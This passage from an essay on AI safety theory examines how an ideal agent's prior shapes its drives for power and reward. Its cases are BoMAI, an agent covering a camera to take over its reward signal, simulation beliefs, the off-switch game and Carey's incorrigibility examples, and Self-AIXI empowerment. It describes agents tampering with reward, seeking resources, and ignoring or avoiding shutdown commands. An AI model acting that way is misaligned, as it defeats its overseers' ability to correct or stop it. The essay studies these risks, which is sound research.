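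The penalty has to be severe enough to outweigh any advantage in simplicity. Suppose the memory-cell hypothesis needs 20 more cells than its rival but is a simpler program, and its simplicity multiplies its weight by 2³⁰. If β is 1/2, the penalty divides its weight by only 2²⁰, so it remains about a thousand times as likely as its rival. If β is 1/4, the penalty divides its weight by 2⁴⁰, so the rival is about a thousand times as likely. Later observations don't change the odds in either case.

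The proof has three steps.

1. The prior gives the true environment a positive weight, so BoMAI's predictions about the results of its own policy eventually become as accurate as one likes.
2. As β approaches zero, so does the probability that BoMAI will keep returning to hypotheses that need more memory than the true environment.
3. Cohen and colleagues assume that any sufficiently accurate hypothesis on which BoMAI could raise its current reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true environment. BoMAI therefore stops using such hypotheses too.

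They do not prove the assumption about memory, but as loose support they report that among the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard of learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory.

BoMAI needs both its short horizon and the memory penalty in its prior. With a short horizon but no memory penalty, it might settle on the memory-cell hypothesis. With the penalty but a long horizon, it would have a reason to gain power between episodes to increase later rewards. Even with both, BoMAI has something like a survival drive within an episode, because if the episode ends early it gets no reward for the remaining steps.

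A preference for hypotheses that need little memory is much less contrived than a threat of hell aimed at one policy, and it resembles earlier priors that penalise computing time. One can still object that Cohen and colleagues chose it to get this result. A more serious problem is that the guarantee applies only in the limit. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue only informally that BoMAI will learn that an early end to the episode means no more reward, and that it will learn this well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. The severe penalty may also slow BoMAI's learning. If the true environment needs 100 more cells than a cruder rival, reducing β from 1/2 to 1/4 means that BoMAI needs 100 more bits of evidence to favour the truth.

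### An agent that takes over its own reward

Two of BoMAI's designers later argued that advanced agents will tend to interfere with their own reward. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) consider an ideal agent that learns about its goal from observations. They find that it "can never disambiguate the message from the referent", meaning that it can never tell the reward signal apart from whatever the signal was supposed to indicate.

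In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen illustrates this with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent. As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera reads.

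Suppose the agent holds a card with a 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. If its reward rises to 1, it has refuted the box hypothesis. No test can refute the camera hypothesis, because the agent's reward is the camera's reading. In this respect the camera hypothesis differs from a belief in hell, which lasts because the agent never tests it.

Whether the agent ever runs the test depends on its prior. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.6 per step by improving the world, loses one step's reward by holding up the card if the box hypothesis is true, and has a discount factor of 0.99. It will try the card if it gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 1.5 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold is about 0.15 per cent.

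The argument therefore needs the premise that an advanced agent is unlikely to have a strong inductive bias towards the goal its designers intended, that is, to strongly favour that hypothesis before it has any data. The main support for this premise is that no observation can refute the rival hypothesis, so data alone will not make the agent settle on the intended goal. Cohen says in the interview that nobody knows how to turn an instruction such as "make the world better" into a program that selects actions accordingly, so designers can't build in the bias that way. That leaves general preferences such as simplicity, which give no obvious reason to favour the box over the camera.

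If the premise is true, the convergent drives become stronger. An agent that has covered the camera has to stop people from removing the card, and more resources would make its control more secure, whatever task it was supposed to perform. In an article for The Decoder, the researchers who wrote the paper conclude that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

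But a general preference can sometimes break the tie in favour of the intended goal, as BoMAI's memory penalty is meant to do. The BoMAI paper's conclusion also goes too far in claiming that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power and that this follows straightforwardly from maximising reward. It doesn't follow for every prior, since an AIXI that believed any interference with the camera would lead to hell would leave the camera alone.

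### An agent that suspects it is in a simulation

Bostrom mentioned in a footnote to his 2012 paper that an agent's instrumental reasons might change if it thought it was in a simulation. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he discussed this as a possible way to control an AI and called it "anthropic capture". According to *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, the AI thinks it may have simulators, so it tries to behave in ways they will reward.

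Suppose that leaving some resources alone is worth 0.5 in the real world and taking them is worth 0.9. In a simulation, the simulators give full reward to an agent that leaves them and nothing to one that takes them. If s is the probability the agent gives to being in such a simulation, then

value of leaving them = 0.5(1 − s) + s

value of taking them = 0.9(1 − s)

The agent leaves the resources alone if s is at least 0.29. This threshold is lower than the 0.44 needed for a threat of hell with the same values, because the simulators reward restraint as well as punishing greed.

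The difference is greater for shutdown. A patient agent accepted shutdown only if a threat of hell was about 89 times as likely as no hell, because it gained almost nothing by obeying. But simulators could restart an obedient agent and give it full reward. If continuing to run in the real world is worth 0.9 and shutting down there is worth 0, the agent accepts shutdown once it assigns such simulators a probability of about 0.47.

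The main difficulty is that the agent has to guess what the simulators want. If it thinks three quarters of possible simulators reward restraint and the rest reward greed just as strongly, it leaves the resources alone only if it assigns a probability of at least 0.44 to being in a simulation of either kind. If it thinks the two kinds are equally common, their effects cancel. If it expects most simulators to reward ambition, suspecting that it is in a simulation strengthens its drive for resources.

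Designers may also be unable to make an AI suspect that it is in a simulation. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that a smart AI released from a synthetic environment would recognise with great confidence that it had left. It grants that a superintelligence might worry a little about being in a larger simulation run by more advanced beings, but says that worry would have little to do with whether its designers had first put it in simulated worlds.

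How much this worry affects AIXI depends on the prior. AIXI's class of environments includes simulations that match the ordinary world exactly until the agent takes something it shouldn't. Like the hells in the previous section, these simulations make AIXI hold back only if they take very few extra bits to describe. AIXI weights programs by their length and has no separate step for counting observers, so it need not be affected by the argument, common among people who take the simulation hypothesis seriously, that simulated observers may greatly outnumber real ones.

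### An agent that is unsure what people want

AIXI observes directly how well it is doing, because its percepts include its reward. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot instead tries to maximise a human's utility while unsure what that utility is. The robot can take an action that could help or harm the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Being off has a utility of 0.

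In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example by the AI researcher Stuart Russell. A robot is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It thinks the booking is equally likely to have any utility between −40 and 60 for her.

- If it books at once, the expected utility is 10, the middle of the range.
- If it switches itself off, the utility is 0.
- If it waits, there is a 60 per cent chance that the booking is good for Alice and she approves. The average utility in those cases is 30. Otherwise she refuses and the utility is 0. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

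Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the human always allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because it expects the human to use the switch only when acting would do harm. For this to hold, the robot must treat her decision as evidence of whether the action is good. If it thought she pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth only 5 and the robot would book at once.

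The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it thinks the utility lies between −10 and 90, booking at once is worth 40 and waiting is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. A robot that is certain of the human's preferences gains nothing by waiting and will defer only if she is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and finds that the choice depends on just five statistics.

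These results assume that the robot's starting beliefs and its model of human preferences are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen when the model is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its reward function and values the −50 outcome at 54. A faulty robot therefore prefers the risky action whatever the human wants, and a shutdown command gives it no reason to stop. In 5 per cent of all cases, the robot is faulty and the risky action is worth −50. These cases lower the expected result by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add, so the human has no strategy with a positive expected result.

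Carey notes that a small modification would produce the same problem with a faulty prior. For example, we could correct the reward function but make the robot too confident that the risky course is worth 2 rather than −50. Shutting down is better than continuing only if the probability of −50 is above 1/26. Suppose the robot thinks the human gives the wrong command once in 200 times. A shutdown command then multiplies the robot's odds of −50 by 199. If those odds started below about 1 to 5,000, the robot still concludes that the human has made a mistake and continues.

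Designers could instead hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown command whatever it believes. Carey shows that this helps, but a faulty robot that knows about the hard-coding may avoid situations in which the human can give the command.

Neth argues that the robot may refuse to defer even if it has made no error in its reasoning. Suppose that with probability ε Alice's answer does not match what she wants, perhaps because the robot misheard her or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Waiting then becomes less valuable, and how much error the robot will tolerate depends on its prior:

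| Robot's belief about the utility | Value of booking at once | Value of waiting | Error rate above which it won't wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 10 | 18 − 26ε | 31% |
| Between −10 and 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41ε | 1.2% |

For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will act without asking. It may still be willing to listen to Alice, but at an error rate of 2 per cent the more confident robot would book the hotel whatever she answered.

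Neth acknowledges that this may be sensible if the robot has a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was supposed to remove the need to specify the right reward function, and he thinks specifying the right prior over human preferences is presumably just as hard. He also argues that agents may avoid free information if they are unsure they will update correctly or if they don't maximise expected utility. Neither reason applies to AIXI, which always updates correctly and maximises expected utility, but misleading answers could affect an ideal agent too.

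Watching people doesn't always correct the robot's prior. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses robots that infer a person's goal by assuming the person acts optimally. If two goals call for exactly the same actions, watching the person doesn't change the robot's beliefs about those goals.

### Does AIXI value control for its own sake?

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) argue that universal agents seek power partly out of an intrinsic drive to keep their options open. Their argument concerns Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that uses a weighted mixture of policies, ζ, to predict its own future actions instead of planning over every possible sequence.

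Their version of Self-AIXI includes a term that measures how far ζ diverges from π*, the policy that is optimal under the universal mixture ξ. The agent tries to reduce this divergence. Hayashi and Takahashi connect it with empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions reveal about what happens next. An agent with eight buttons that lead to eight different results can have 3 bits of empowerment, while one whose buttons all do the same thing has none. They define variational empowerment as

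variational empowerment = empowerment − divergence between π* and ζ

Variational empowerment rises as the agent's policy approaches π*, and they conclude that improving the policy also leads the agent to seek control. In their example, an agent chooses between a region with many possible actions and one with few. If both offer the same short-term reward, an agent that cares only about reward may be indifferent, but one that seeks empowerment prefers the region with more actions.

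This kind of power-seeking depends on the prior, because π* does. Suppose a dogmatic prior makes waiting in a corner optimal. If Self-AIXI starts out waiting half the time, the divergence between π* and its policy is 1 bit, and this falls to zero once the agent always waits. The agent's variational empowerment has then risen by 1 bit, although the agent has gained no control over anything.

A bonus for empowerment itself would depend on the prior too, because the agent has to estimate how much control each action would give it. An agent that is 99 per cent sure that every departure from its policy leads to the same blank hell expects departing to give it almost no control.

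Hayashi and Takahashi also write that AIXI eventually behaves optimally in any environment to which its prior gives some weight, but Orseau's result and Leike and Hutter's theorem rule this out. For Self-AIXI, they cite a weaker convergence result, in which the value of its policy approaches the best possible value as measured by ξ. Self-AIXI can therefore inherit AIXI's mistaken expectations of harm. They describe their study as primarily theoretical and report no experiments.

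### What changes in each case

| Case | What changes | Effect on the drives |
|---|---|---|
| BoMAI | The horizon, supported by a belief about the world | Probably removes the drive for outside power in the long run |
| Camera and box | A belief about what produces the reward | Strengthens the drives if the agent takes the camera hypothesis seriously |
| Simulation | A belief about the world | Weakens or strengthens the drives, depending on what the simulators reward |
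| Off-switch game | A belief about the goal | Removes resistance to shutdown if the robot trusts the human's judgement enough |
| Self-AIXI | Nothing beyond AIXI's own prior | Leads to power-seeking only if the prior makes power look useful |

In the case of the camera and the box, AIXI faces a factual question about where reward comes from, because its goal is reward by definition. To the designers, though, an agent that covers the camera has misunderstood its goal.

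The usual convergence argument concerns agents that know their goals and have a future to protect, so BoMAI and the off-switch robot do not directly contradict it. BoMAI's goal ends with the episode, and the off-switch robot treats a shutdown command as evidence about its goal. The simulation case is a more direct test because it changes only the agent's belief about the world, not its goal or horizon. In the example above, the agent takes the resources if it gives simulators who favour restraint a 25 per cent chance, but not if it gives them a 35 per cent chance, and neither number is obviously unreasonable.
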